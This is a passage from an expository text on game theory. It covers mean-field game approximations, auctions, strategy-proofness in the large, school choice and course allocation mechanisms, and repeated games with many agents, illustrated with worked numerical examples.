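which is largest at q = q₀/2. The firm gains bq₀²/(4n), and it does so by halving its output. The table shows the results for a = $20, c = $10 and b = $0.10, which make q₀ equal to 100 units.

| Firms | Output per firm in the finite equilibrium | Price above cost | Largest gain from leaving the price-taking profile | Output that achieves it |
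|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 | $0.91 | $25.00 | 50 |
| 100 | 99.0 | $0.10 | $2.50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 99.99 | $0.001 | $0.025 | 50 |

The gain shrinks because the whole profit curve flattens as n grows, but the curve still peaks at half of q₀. A small epsilon therefore does little to restrict what each firm produces. Suppose half of 100 firms produced 200 units each and the other half produced nothing. An analyst who assumed the mean-field output would get the average right but every firm's output wrong, yet the price would still equal cost and no firm could gain more than $10 by changing its output alone.

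Small errors per firm can also add up. In the mean-field model, the industry's total profit is zero. In the finite equilibrium, it is $980 with 100 firms and almost $1,000 with 10,000, because each of the n firms earns a profit roughly proportional to 1/n.

Behaviour is much easier to predict if each firm's payoff has a sharp peak that doesn't flatten as the number of firms grows. Suppose the cost of an extra unit rises steadily with output, from $10 for the first unit to $15 for the fiftieth. Price-takers then produce 50 units each. With 100 firms, a firm that deviates does best by producing 49.5 units and gains only about a cent. Near a peak, the loss from missing the best choice by a distance d is about half the curvature times d². If the curvature stays the same as the group grows, a firm with little to gain must already be close to its best choice. In the market with constant costs,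 the curvature shrinks like 1/n, so a small possible gain doesn't guarantee that the firm is close to its best choice.

### Errors that grow over time

In a game with many periods, today's distribution of the population affects tomorrow's, so a small chance difference can grow. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, describe this growth by a number L, the largest factor by which a gap between two population distributions can multiply in one period. For a game of H periods, they prove that an agent who leaves the mean-field strategy gains at most a constant times

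H²(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)/√n.

If agents' movements between states don't depend on the population, gaps can't grow, and the bound is of order H³/√n. But if L is 2 and H is 20, the sum in brackets is about a million, and it takes about a trillion agents for √n to offset that sum alone.

Yardim and colleagues constructed a game in which the growth happens, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. Each player starts at Left or Right with equal probability. A round has two periods. In the first, each player picks action A or B and moves to one of four intermediate states, one for each combination of side and action. In the second, all players return to Left or Right at random, with probabilities that depend on how many players came from each side. If equal numbers came from each side, each destination has probability one half. Otherwise the probabilities exaggerate the difference, and if the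 difference is large enough, everyone goes to the same side.

With infinitely many players, the two sides stay exactly equal, and the unique mean-field equilibrium is for each player to choose A or B by tossing a fair coin. With finitely many, chance makes one side slightly larger, and the imbalance grows at least fivefold per round until one side dominates. Suppose it grows exactly fivefold, and ignore any further chance variation. Among 10,000 players, the larger side typically starts with about 50.5% and has 52.5% after one round, 62.5% after two and everyone after three. Among a million players, it typically starts with about 50.05% and takes only two more rounds to include everyone.

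The rewards in this game make the coin toss a poor strategy once all the players are in one place. An agent's possible gain from switching strategies therefore grows in proportion to H unless n is at least of order 2ᴴ. This is the fastest growth possible, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 in each period. Chance variation in the starting positions is enough to tip the crowd toward one place, even if no player has noticeable influence. Yardim and colleagues remark that another strategy, the same in every period, has an exploitability per period of at most order (log n)/H. A good approximate equilibrium therefore exists in long games of this kind, but the mean-field model gives a different strategy.

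Their results for games without a fixed end are similar. In these games, agents discount a reward t periods away by γᵗ, and the population's distribution stays constant in a mean-field equilibrium. If gaps between distributions never grow, the gain is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√n). Without that assumption, for any γ above 1/√2, or about 0.71, there are games in which the gain is at least of order

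n^(−log₂(1/γ)).

The threshold for γ is the point where growth in the imbalance offsets discounting. In these games the imbalance at least doubles every two periods, while discounting multiplies the weight of rewards by γ² over the same time. If 2γ² is above 1, the later, larger imbalances matter more. With γ = 0.9, the number of players must rise about 96-fold to halve this lower bound, compared with fourfold under the 1/√n rule. With γ = 0.99, it must rise more than 10²⁰-fold.

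These are worst cases, and typical populations may not behave this way. Because of them, though, an analyst should check whether the population amplifies small imbalances, as a crowd does when people follow the majority. If it does, a large n is weak evidence that the approximation is good over a long horizon.

### Faster and slower rates

How quickly the gain shrinks depends partly on what the deviating agent can see. In the beach example from the start, a guest who doesn't know how many others have gone can gain at most 1/(4n) over tossing a coin. The beach's value is linear in the size of the crowd, so chance variation in the crowd doesn't affect her expected payoff. A guest who could count the others first would go only when it was worthwhile, and would gain about 0.2/√n over the coin toss. With 100 guests, these gains are 0.0025 and 0.020. With 10,000, they are 0.000025 and 0.002.

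In some games, even an agent who knows everyone's type and current state can gain at most order 1/n by deviating from her mean-field strategy. Liu (2026) proves this in *Nash Bounds for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Games with Continuous Types* for games where each agent controls a quantity that also drifts at random, and her costs are quadratic in that quantity, her action and the population average. Liu shows that her gain is a weighted average of the squared distance between her best response and her mean-field strategy, plus a smaller term from the model's bonus for randomising. The population average differs from its predicted path by about 1/√n, so the distance between the strategies is also about 1/√n, and its square is about 1/n.

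Curvature explains the difference between the two examples. The guest must choose between the beach and the hotel, so even a slightly emptier beach can change her decision completely. When the average changes slightly, Liu's agent adjusts her action slightly, which is worth very little near the peak of her payoff. Cecchin and Fischer report an earlier 1/n result by Basna and co-authors that also relies on strictly convex costs, in games where the agents' controls affect their movements linearly.

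Liu's rate also requires independent noise and either independent types or a fixed set of types whose average response is close enough to the predicted path. The predicted path must also be an exact fixed point. If the analyst has computed it inexactly, the bound includes the square of the discrepancy, which doesn't shrink as the group grows.

Some other recent bounds shrink more slowly than 1/√n. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which a leader announces a policy and many followers respond, each after a delay that the others can't observe. Payoffs may depend on the followers' whole distribution, not only on an average. A sample's distribution approaches the true one slowly in many dimensions, because the agents are spread thinly over a large space. The rate returns to 1/√n if payoffs and movements depend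 on the distribution only through averages.

| Result | Setting | The bound shrinks like | Growth in n that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Linear dynamics, quadratic costs, independent noise | 1/n | 2 times |
| Cecchin and Fischer | Finitely many states, continuous time | 1/√n | 4 times |
| Bensoussan and colleagues | Leader and followers, dependence through averages | 1/√n | 4 times |
| Cont and Hu | Fixed number of groups, states and actions with three dimensions in total | 1/n^(1/3) | 8 times |
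| Bensoussan and colleagues | Leader and followers, general dependence, eight-dimensional states, delays from a discrete list | 1/n^(1/8) | 256 times |

All of these are upper bounds, so the true gain may be much smaller. Cont and Hu apply their method to a market where firms choose how much to produce and how much raw material to order. Their general bound uses the joint distribution of inventories, production and orders. But the price in that market depends only on average production, and the random error in an average of n independent choices shrinks like 1/√n, whatever the dimension of the full distribution.

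### Groups and networks

The standard argument assumes that one average describes every agent's situation. Suppose the firms in the earlier market are divided equally between two cities. The price in each city depends on a weighted average of output, with a weight of 0.8 on local firms and 0.2 on those in the other city. A unit costs $10 to make in the first city and $12 in the second. For prices to equal costs, firms must produce about 107 units each in the first city and 73 in the second. A model with a single average and a cost of $11 predicts 90 units per firm in both cities. This matches the true overall average, but the predicted price of $11 is wrong by a dollar in each city, and adding firms doesn't reduce the error.

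Giving each city its own average solves the problem. This is a small case of Cont and Hu's multi-group approach. In their market example, they group firms by production, raw material and storage costs, and replace each firm's costs with its group's average.

When agents differ in whom they interact with, the analyst may need a separate average for every position in the network. A graphon makes this possible. It is a symmetric function G(u, v) that gives the strength of the tie between agents at positions u and v, where positions run from 0 to 1. If f(v) is the contribution of an agent at position v, such as her output, then an agent at position u faces the average

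Z(u) = ∫ G(u, v) f(v) dv.

In a graphon equilibrium, almost every agent's strategy is a best response to her own Z(u), and all the strategies together produce these averages. Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, allow f to depend on agents' actions as well as their states. In one of their examples, traders push prices down as they sell off their holdings. Amini, Cao and colleagues also prove an approximation result for finite networks.

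Graphons describe the limits of dense networks, in which the typical agent's number of ties grows in proportion to the population. They don't make the mean-field approximation accurate for the line of magnetic spins, where each spin has two neighbours however long the line is.

### Several equilibria

The epsilon-Nash argument applies to any mean-field equilibrium, so if a game has several, we can't use it to predict which one a group will reach. Suppose that effort costs every crowd worker 10 cents, instead of varying between workers, and that everyone reports honestly. As before, effort raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 and is worth 0.3 × (2q − 1) dollars when peers average q. If nobody tries, effort is worth only 6 cents, so nobody trying is an equilibrium. Everyone trying is another, because effort is then worth 24 cents. In a third equilibrium, each worker tries with probability 2/9. Peers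 then average 2/3, so effort is worth exactly 10 cents and workers are indifferent between trying and not trying.

All three are exact equilibria in any group of two or more workers. A worker is not her own peer, and her expected bonus is linear in her peers' accuracy, so the mean-field approximation makes no error. The requester still can't tell whether to expect an accuracy of 60%, 67% or 90%.

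The extra equilibria arise because effort by some workers makes effort more valuable to the rest. Guo and Laurière give an example in which animals are safest staying with their group. If two sites are equally good, gathering at either is an equilibrium. With the payoffs in the example, gathering at a worse site is also an equilibrium, as long as the site has some value, because an animal that leaves the group gets nothing.

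In markets and on crowded beaches, an option becomes less attractive as more agents choose it. Lasry and Lions turned this idea into a condition that rules out multiple equilibria. The form that Guo and Laurière use has two requirements. Agents' movements must not depend on the population. Also, for any two different distributions, if the difference in reward for each combination of state and action is multiplied by the difference in the number of agents there, the products must add up to a negative number. Any two equilibria then have the same distribution of states and actions at every time.

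In the market with constant costs, the corresponding product of the differences in price and average quantity is −b times the square of the difference in average quantity. This is negative whenever the average quantities differ, so the average quantity is unique. The example with half the firms shut down shows that individual firms' outputs are not unique.

### Computing an equilibrium

Replacing n agents with one distribution makes a game much easier to write down, but not always easier to solve. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate mean-field equilibrium is, in general, PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its hardest members, called complete, include finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm solves these complete problems in polynomial time.

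One of the proofs turns a two-player game into a mean-field game. Half the agents represent the first player and half the second. In the first period, each agent picks one of her player's strategies. In the second, she receives the average payoff of that strategy against the mix of strategies in the other half. In an equilibrium, each half uses only strategies that do best against the other half's mix, so the two mixes form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for finding equilibria of all mean-field games would therefore also find Nash equilibria of all two-player games quickly.

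This construction needs only two periods, rewards that are linear in the population's distribution, and movements that don't depend on the population. The required accuracy is part of the problem's input, so a method that is fast at moderate accuracy may still exist. For more general rewards, Yardim and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even at a fixed accuracy. In games without a fixed end, finding a stable distribution can be PPAD-complete even when the agents' strategy is already known.

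An equilibrium is easier to compute when agents' movements don't depend on the population and rewards satisfy a condition like that of Lasry and Lions. Under these conditions, which also make the equilibrium unique, simple learning procedures converge to it. In one such procedure, fictitious play, agents repeatedly respond to the average of past behaviour.

### Whether finite equilibria converge to mean-field ones

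Cecchin and Fischer distinguish two ways of connecting a mean-field game to finite games. Approximation means showing that a mean-field equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium of a large finite game. Convergence means determining whether the exact equilibria of finite games approach a mean-field equilibrium as the number of agents grows. Everything above except the market's exact equilibrium concerns approximation.

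A mean-field equilibrium can be an approximate equilibrium of the finite game and still be far from every exact one. In Carmona and Podczeck's game, where everyone receives the average of the numbers picked, a player who treats that average as fixed is indifferent between all numbers. Every profile is therefore a mean-field equilibrium, including the one in which everybody picks 0 and earns nothing. In any finite group, the only exact equilibrium is for everybody to pick 1 and earn 1. These finite equilibria converge to a mean-field equilibrium, but infinitely many other mean-field equilibria are far from them.

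Proving convergence is harder than proving approximation when each player's strategy can depend on the states of all the others. One method uses the master equation, whose solution gives the equilibrium for every starting time and distribution. If that solution is unique and smooth, the finite equilibria converge. According to Cecchin and Fischer, two 2017 papers applied this method to games with finitely many states, and one of them verified the requirement under the Lasry–Lions conditions. An earlier result by Gomes and co-authors did not need the master equation but held only for short horizons.

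Without conditions of this kind, finite equilibria may approach something that isn't a mean-field equilibrium. Guo and Laurière cite counterexamples by Doncel and co-authors. Convergence can fail, for instance, when players' strategies react to what one other player did earlier, because a model with a fixed average can't represent such reactions.

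## Whether agents who take the average as given report truthfully

Many markets and public schemes ask people to report their types, as when bidders state what an item is worth to them or parents rank schools. A mechanism is a rule that turns these reports into outcomes. An agent might misreport to move a price or some other average in her favour, or because a false report gets her more at the same price. Being a small part of a large group removes only the motive to move the average.

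### Two auctions

A promoter auctions thousands of identical tickets, and each bidder wants one. The highest bids win. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same clearing price, here the highest losing bid. In a pay-as-bid auction, every winner pays what she bid. Suppose one bidder has no effect on the bid needed to win and thinks that bid is equally likely to be anything between $50 and $70.

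In the uniform-price auction, she should bid her true value. She then wins whenever the price is below what the ticket is worth to her, and her bid doesn't affect what she pays. In the pay-as-bid auction, a truthful bid gains her nothing even if she wins. If her value is $80 and she bids b, she wins with probability (b − 50)/20 and gains 80 − b, so her expected gain is

(80 − b)(b − 50)/20.

This is largest when she bids $65.

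| Her value | Best bid, uniform price | Expected gain | Best bid, pay-as-bid | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $2.50 | $55 | $1.25 |
| $80 | $80 | $20.00 | $65 | $11.25 |
| $100 | $100 | $40.00 | $70 | $30.00 |

A bidder in a large auction is right to ignore her influence on the clearing price under both pay-as-bid and uniform pricing, but she has reason to bid truthfully only under uniform pricing. Real bidders seem to behave accordingly. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) cites studies of government securities auctions that found considerable underbidding under pay-as-bid rules and very little under uniform pricing, even with as few as 13 bidders.

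### Strategy-proofness in the large

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report and however many of them there are. This is a demanding standard, and in many settings it conflicts with efficiency or fairness. Azevedo and Budish proposed a weaker one. Let φₙ(r, m) be the lottery over outcomes that an agent faces if she reports r and the other n − 1 reports are independent draws from a distribution m. Let uₜ be the value of such a lottery to an agent whose true type is t. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every ε above zero and every m that gives each type some probability,

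uₜ(φₙ(t, m)) ≥ uₜ(φₙ(r, m)) − ε

for all t and r once n is large enough. In words, lying gains an agent almost nothing in a large group, whatever the distribution of the others' reports. She doesn't need to know that distribution, and the others may be lying themselves.

The definition makes the others' reports random because one bidder can sometimes move the price in an auction of any size. Suppose the promoter sells 1,000 tickets at a uniform price equal to the highest losing bid. 999 bidders offer $100 for one ticket each, and many others offer $10. One more bidder wants two tickets and values each at $100. If she bids $100 for both, there are 1,001 bids of $100, so the price is $100 and she gains nothing. If she bids $100 for one and $11 for the other, she wins one ticket at a price of $11 and gains $89. She would gain the same amount with a million tickets and 999,999 rivals bidding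 $100.

Now suppose there are 1,998 other bidders, and each independently values a ticket at $100 or $10 with equal probability. The trick helps only if exactly 999 of them have the high value, which happens 1.8% of the time, and otherwise it changes nothing. Its expected gain is $1.59, which falls to 16 cents with 100,000 tickets and 199,998 other bidders. The uniform-price auction therefore meets Azevedo and Budish's standard, although it would fail one that required the gain from misreporting to be small for every possible set of reports. A bidder who could see the other bids before placing her own might still profit.

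To classify mechanisms, Azevedo and Budish proved that every envy-free mechanism that treats agents with the same report alike is strategy-proof in the large. A mechanism is envy-free if no agent prefers another's outcome to her own, judging by the preferences she reported. An agent who pretends to be another type receives that type's outcome and slightly shifts the distribution of reports. She can't gain from the other type's outcome, because the mechanism is envy-free. The shift becomes negligible as the number of agents, n, grows, because the number making each report already varies by chance by an amount of order √n, which is much larger than the effect of one report.

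The possible gain from misreporting shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√n. The theorem also covers mechanisms that break ties by lottery, provided that nobody envies an agent with a worse lottery number. For these mechanisms the guaranteed rate is only about 1/n^(1/4), so halving the bound requires 16 times as many agents instead of four times as many.

In the uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price, so no winner envies another. In the pay-as-bid auction, a winner who paid $70 envies one who paid $55. Envy alone doesn't prove that an agent in a large group can gain by lying, so for mechanisms that fail the standard, Azevedo and Budish found a distribution of reports against which lying is beneficial. Their classification fits the evidence well. The mechanisms in which researchers had documented harmful misreporting all fail the standard. The evidence on mechanisms that meet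 it is favourable but, as Azevedo and Budish acknowledge, incomplete.

### School choice

The Boston mechanism, a method of assigning students to schools, fails the standard. In a simplified one-round version, each student names one school, and a school with too many applicants picks among them at random. Suppose school A has places for 20% of students and school B for 30%. Every student values A at 1, B at 0.6 and getting no place at 0.

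If every student names her true favourite, A, each has a 20% chance of a place and an expected value of 0.2. A student who names B instead is certain to get in, which is worth 0.6 to her. This is true with 500 students or 50,000, and she only needs to know that A is popular. In equilibrium, about 53% of students name A and 47% name B, and either choice has an expected value of 0.38.

Not all families work this out. Azevedo and Budish cite research on Boston in which some parents strategically ranked a less popular school highly, while others wasted their top choices on schools they had little chance of getting. Some children in the second group got none of the schools their parents had asked for.

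Azevedo and Budish show how to repair mechanisms of this kind. The repaired version asks students for their preferences, calculates the equilibrium chances of admission from the distribution of reports, and then names the best school for each student given those chances. One student in a large group can't noticeably change the chances, and the mechanism makes the best choice for her given them, so she has no reason to lie. They prove this works for any mechanism whose equilibria vary continuously with the distribution of types. But families may find the repaired mechanism hard to understand, and they have to report how strongly they prefer one school to another, which is harder than ranking them.

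### Prices in large markets

Roberts and Postlewaite proved in 1976 that a trader's gain from misreporting her demand to move prices tends to zero as an exchange economy grows, provided, as Azevedo and Budish explain, that prices vary continuously with the reports. If demand and prices respond smoothly, the gain typically falls like 1/n², because a trader can change the price by only about 1/n for each unit of demand she withholds, and she does best to withhold only about 1/n units. The firms with rising costs in the earlier quantity-setting example gain little for the same reason.

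In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit offers, and a rule sets a single price. Suppose there are m buyers and m sellers, each trading one unit, with independent values and costs spread evenly between $0 and $100. The price is the (m + 1)th lowest of the 2m bids and offers. A seller who trades never sets this price, so she should report her true cost. A buyer sometimes does, so she bids less than her value v. In equilibrium she bids

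mv/(m + 1).

A buyer with a value of $80 bids $40 when there is one trader on each side, $72.73 when there are ten, and $79.21 when there are a hundred. Bidding less saves her money only if her own bid sets the price, and she risks losing the trade to the next bid or offer below hers. With m traders on each side, bids and offers are about 1/m apart, so she can't safely bid below her value by much more than that.

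Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams showed in 1994 that, in general, misreporting in double auctions with m buyers, m sellers and independent private values shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the share of possible gains from trade lost to it shrinks at least as fast as 1/m². In the example, this share is a quarter with one buyer and one seller. The loss shrinks faster than the misreporting because, in a larger market, misreporting mainly blocks trades between people whose values are within about 1/m of each other. Each of these trades is worth little, and there are only a few of them, while the total number of trades is proportional to m.

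### Course allocation at Wharton

The University of Pennsylvania's business school, Wharton, used to allocate course places by an auction in which students bid points. Even a student who took every price as given had reason to misreport her preferences. If she expected a course she loved to have spare places, she would do best to bid almost nothing for it and save her points for other courses.

In 2013 Wharton replaced the auction with Course Match, which is based on a mechanism Budish designed. Students rate the courses, and each student gets a budget of artificial money nearly equal to the budgets of others in her group. A computer finds prices at which demand roughly matches the number of places, then buys each student the best schedule she can afford. At given prices, a student can only lose by misstating her preferences, because the computer would then choose her schedule using the wrong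 preferences. Wharton told students in its training slides, which Azevedo and Budish quote: "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)."

*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) compares student surveys from the last year of the auction and the first year of the new system. The share of students who gave one of the top two ratings rose from 28% to 65% for the fairness of the allocation and from 45% to 64% for satisfaction with their own schedule. In the autumn semester, the share of second-year students with none of the 20 most expensive courses fell from 32% to 13%. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure whether students reported truthfully.

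Students may also fail to report their preferences accurately even when they try. Before Wharton adopted the new system, Budish and Kessler tested it on 132 of the school's students and told them to be truthful (*Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, 2016). Each student used both the new system and the auction to build a schedule from 25 real courses, then chose between pairs of schedules. These choices often conflicted with the preferences the student had entered, and the mistakes made the new system's results noticeably worse. It still did better than the auction on every measure of efficiency and fairness they used, although not all the differences were statistically significant.

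The claim that one student can't gain by misreporting is harder to check. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, point out that the general theorem is nearly useless here because it requires many more students than possible types, and a type is a ranking of every possible schedule. They wrote a program to search for profitable misreports, using real preference data from three business schools and a much faster version of the allocation algorithm.

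The program found almost no profitable misreports at two of the schools. At the third, which had about 500 students, it found profitable misreports for 15 of them, with an average gain of 8.5%, even though the mechanism was strategy-proof in the large. In these tests the program had access to the other students' preferences. Without that information, it found profitable misreports for 11 students, with an average gain of 4.7%.

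In one of the tricks, a student pretends to like a course with unlimited places less than she does. The fast algorithm adjusts students' budgets slightly to make supply and demand match, but it must not leave a student envying someone with a worse lottery number. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last place in a computing course. Alice also wants to do independent study, which has unlimited places and costs nothing, and she prefers it to the computing course. The algorithm can therefore lower her budget and give Bob the place without counting her as envious. If she pretends to like independent study less than the computing course, the algorithm has to count her as envious whenever Bob gets the place and her lottery number is better. This improves her chance of getting the computing course, and she can still have the independent study.

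Alice barely affects the price of any course, but she gains because her report changes her own budget, which the argument from price-taking assumes is fixed. The researchers had not predicted this trick in more than a year of work on the algorithm. They then changed the envy rule to compare Alice's schedule with Bob's courses plus any free ones. Under the new rule, the program found a profitable misreport for only one student at that school, with a gain of 0.02%. Under the draft system used at Harvard Business School, it found profitable misreports for 107 students, with an average gain of 23.5%. The program tried only simple changes to course ratings, so more complicated tricks may remain. Two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells the system.

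### Limiting influence by adding noise

A designer can also make each agent's influence small on purpose. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of why this may be necessary. Each person goes to the beach or the mountains and gets a higher payoff when more people go to the same place. Beach lovers get up to 10 at the beach and up to 5 in the mountains, and mountain lovers get the reverse. One person's choice hardly affects anyone else. But suppose a coordinator collects everyone's type and sends them all to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority, and to the mountains otherwise. With 501 mountain lovers and 500 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach. If one mountain lover refuses to take part, the coordinator counts 500 of each and sends everyone to the mountains, which raises her payoff from 5 to 10.

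Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any set of results by at most e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. Kearns and colleagues use a variant, joint differential privacy, which applies this limit to the recommendations that everyone else receives. A person's own recommendation can still depend fully on her type, as it must to suit her. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, she can gain only about ε by using her report to influence what the others do.

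The noise makes decisions less accurate. Suppose 1,001 people vote, and the organiser adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to the number of yes votes before checking for a majority. With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 votes. One voter can then change the probability of a yes outcome by at most about 0.05, even when the vote is 501 to 500. But the side with fewer votes wins 48% of the time at 501 to 500, 7% at 520 to 481, and 0.4% at 550 to 451.

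The noise matters less as the group grows, since an error of 14 votes among 100,001 people makes little difference unless the vote is very close. The organiser can also use a smaller ε for larger groups. If ε is 1/√n, one voter's influence on the result is at most about 1/(2√n), and the noise is about 1.4/√n as a share of the electorate, so both tend to zero as n grows.

Kearns and colleagues apply the same idea to the harder problem of computing an approximate equilibrium and recommending an action to each player. They prove that if one player's action has little effect on the others' payoffs, the combined error from the noise and the approximation tends to zero as the number of players grows. Players then have almost nothing to gain by opting out or ignoring the advice. However, the result assumes that participants report their types truthfully or that the coordinator can check them.

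Ordinary differential privacy limits the gain from lying, as Kearns and colleagues note, but it limits the loss in the same way. A voter with an influence of 0.05 has little reason either to lie or to take care to report truthfully. Some designers therefore combine a private mechanism with another that punishes false reports.

### Buyers who know too little

Even if no buyer can noticeably move the price, a large market can settle on a price well below what the goods are worth. *An Informationally-Robust Market Model of Perfect Competition* (Brooks, Du and Zhang, 2025) studies markets in which buyers decide whether to order before they know the price. In one example, N buyers can order a single item, worth 0 or 1 to all of them with equal probability. The price is the share of buyers who order, so one order raises it by only 1/N. If several buyers order, one of them gets the item at random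 and pays the price.

Half the buyers know the item's value, and the other half have no information about it. In one equilibrium, the informed buyers order only when the item is worth 1, and the uninformed never order. The price is then ½ when the item is worth 1 and zero when it is worthless. The average price is ¼, although the item is worth ½ on average, and adding buyers doesn't eliminate the difference.

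An uninformed buyer can lose on average by ordering an item that costs half its average value. Suppose there are 100 buyers. If the item is worth 1, she competes with 50 informed buyers, so she has a 1 in 51 chance of gaining 49 cents, which is worth 0.96 cents on average. If it is worthless, nobody else orders it, so she is certain to get it and lose 1 cent. She therefore loses slightly on average, and the same is true for any larger number of buyers.

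Brooks and colleagues prove that if supply is also almost inelastic, the average price approaches the average value, whatever the buyers know and whichever equilibrium they play. Supply is almost inelastic when the price climbs from low to high within a narrow range of total orders. For example, with a million buyers, the price could rise from 0 to 1 as the share who order goes from 49.9% to 50.1%. Each order in that range would still raise the price by only 0.0005. The share who order would then stay close to 50% whether or not the item was valuable, so winning it would no longer be a sign that informed buyers had stayed away.

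This is a strong condition, and many real supply curves don't meet it. Without it, Brooks and colleagues can guarantee only that total welfare in a large market is at least as high as it would be if no buyer had private information, and even that requires the effect of one order on the price to vanish.

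## What happens when others can observe and react to one agent

An agent who barely moves the average may still need to consider how the others will respond. If they see what she did and all react, their reaction can lower her payoff far more than we would expect from her effect on the average.

Suppose N farmers share a canal, and each season every farmer decides whether to help clean it. Helping costs a farmer 0.4, and every farmer receives a benefit equal to the share of farmers who helped. If there is only one season and N is at least 3, nobody helps, because a farmer who stays home saves 0.4 and loses only 1/N.

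Now suppose the farmers do this every season, and a payoff next season counts δ times as much as one this season, where δ is the discount factor. They all help until someone stays at home, and after that nobody helps again. A farmer who always helps gets 0.6 each season, while one who stays at home gets almost 1 once and then nothing. Helping is better whenever δ is at least 0.4, whether there are ten farmers or ten million.

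With a continuum of farmers who see only the share that helped, the arrangement breaks down. One absence leaves the share unchanged, so the others can't respond to it, and nobody has a reason to help. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, call it a paradox that a dynamic game with finitely many agents can have radically different equilibria from the same game with a continuum, and show that the paradox is general in a simple strategic setting. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, attribute the difference to detection. In a finite group, agents who observe play exactly can see and punish even a tiny deviation by one agent.

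### A seller who waits for each buyer

Levine and Pesendorfer apply the paradox to corporate takeovers, to governments that may go back on announced policies, and to a monopolist who sells a durable good. The monopolist posts a price each period and can't commit to future prices. Montez (2013), in *Inefficient Sales Delays by a Durable-Good Monopoly*, reviews the two classic predictions for this market.

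Suppose the product costs nothing to make, 1,000 buyers value it at $1,000 and another 1,000 value it at $100. Once the high-value buyers have bought, the seller will want to cut the price to $100. In the continuum version, a high-value buyer's decision has no effect on when the cut comes, so she waits for it. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that the seller would then have to open with a low price. This result generally holds in later models with a continuum of buyers when the seller can change prices quickly. In this example, the seller would earn about $200,000.

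With finitely many buyers, the seller can keep the price at $1,000 until every high-value buyer has bought. A high-value buyer gains nothing by waiting, because the price won't fall until after she buys. The seller earns almost $1.1 million. Economists call this the Pacman strategy, after the video game, because the seller eats her way down the demand curve.

The strategy works only if the seller would wait for a single buyer. If one high-value buyer is holding out, cutting the price brings in $100,100 now, while waiting brings in $1,000 now and $100,000 a period later. Waiting is better if delaying the $100,000 by a period costs the seller less than $900. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this means she must be able to change her price at least every 33 days. With a million buyers of each kind, she must be able to change it every 47 minutes. The Pacman strategy can therefore work in a market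 of any finite size if the seller can change her price often enough, but a seller who changes it once a month can't use the strategy in a large enough market.

Even a small market can have several equilibria. Montez studies a market with two high-value buyers and very frequent price changes. With these valuations, the Pacman outcome is the only equilibrium if there are fewer than nine low-value buyers, because the seller then loses less by making the low-value buyers wait than she gains from one high-value buyer. With more than nine, Coase's outcome is also an equilibrium, and the seller's equilibrium profit can take any value between the two.

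With 12 low-value buyers, the seller can also hold the price at, say, $200 until one of the two high-value buyers buys, and then cut it to $100. Each high-value buyer would like the other to buy first. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the first purchase happens after seven and a half months on average.

The treatment of prices also matters. Von der Fehr and Kuhn (1995), in *Coase versus Pacman*, found that with a continuum of buyers and a smallest unit of money, such as the cent, Coase's outcome is generically the only equilibrium if buyers are patient enough. They also found that many outcomes are possible when the numbers of buyers and possible prices are both finite, as in real markets.

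### Noise that hides one agent

Levine and Pesendorfer show that the paradox disappears if agents observe one another's actions with noise, provided the noise in the aggregate doesn't vanish too fast as the group grows. Suppose each of N farmers decides whether to help but, independently of the others, ends up doing the opposite 5% of the time. The share who help then has a standard deviation of about 0.22/√N, while one farmer's decision shifts the expected share by 0.9/N, which shrinks faster as N grows. Her decision can change the probability of any event that depends on total turnout by at most about 1.65/√N, which is 0.16 for 100 farmers and 0.016 for 10,000. If the noise shrank faster than 1/N, her absence would become easier to spot as the group grew.

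This limits what the others can do to motivate her. Planning to stay at home saves her 0.36 on average. If δ is 0.95 and her payoff in any future season can vary by at most 1, her future losses are worth at most 19 today. Her expected loss from planning to stay at home is therefore at most 19 × 1.65/√N, which is less than 0.36 once there are more than about 7,600 farmers. In a larger group, no system of rewards and punishments based on past turnout can persuade anyone to help.

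Economists knew results of this kind for markets well before 1995. In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (1982, first appeared in 1980), Green showed that firms in a market with many participants are not visible enough to sustain collusion unless information is extraordinarily precise. Sabourian extended the result in 1990 to repeated games in which each player's payoff depends on her own action and an anonymous aggregate outcome. In every equilibrium, long-run players behave myopically, doing approximately what is best for them in the current round.

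According to Pai and colleagues, Green considered only trigger strategies, like the farmers' rule of stopping for good after one absence, and both Green and Sabourian assumed that everyone sees the same signal. *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 2001) dropped the assumption of anonymity and gave a simpler proof, based on the limit on how many agents can be pivotal.

Pai and colleagues use differential privacy to measure how well the noise hides an agent. Kearns and colleagues used the same limit on one person's influence to design mechanisms. If the signals are private enough for a given δ, play in every round must be close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. This holds even when each player receives a different signal, but the equilibrium may then be a correlated one, in which players coordinate through their signals. Unlike the earlier limit theorems,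 this result gives explicit bounds for a finite group.

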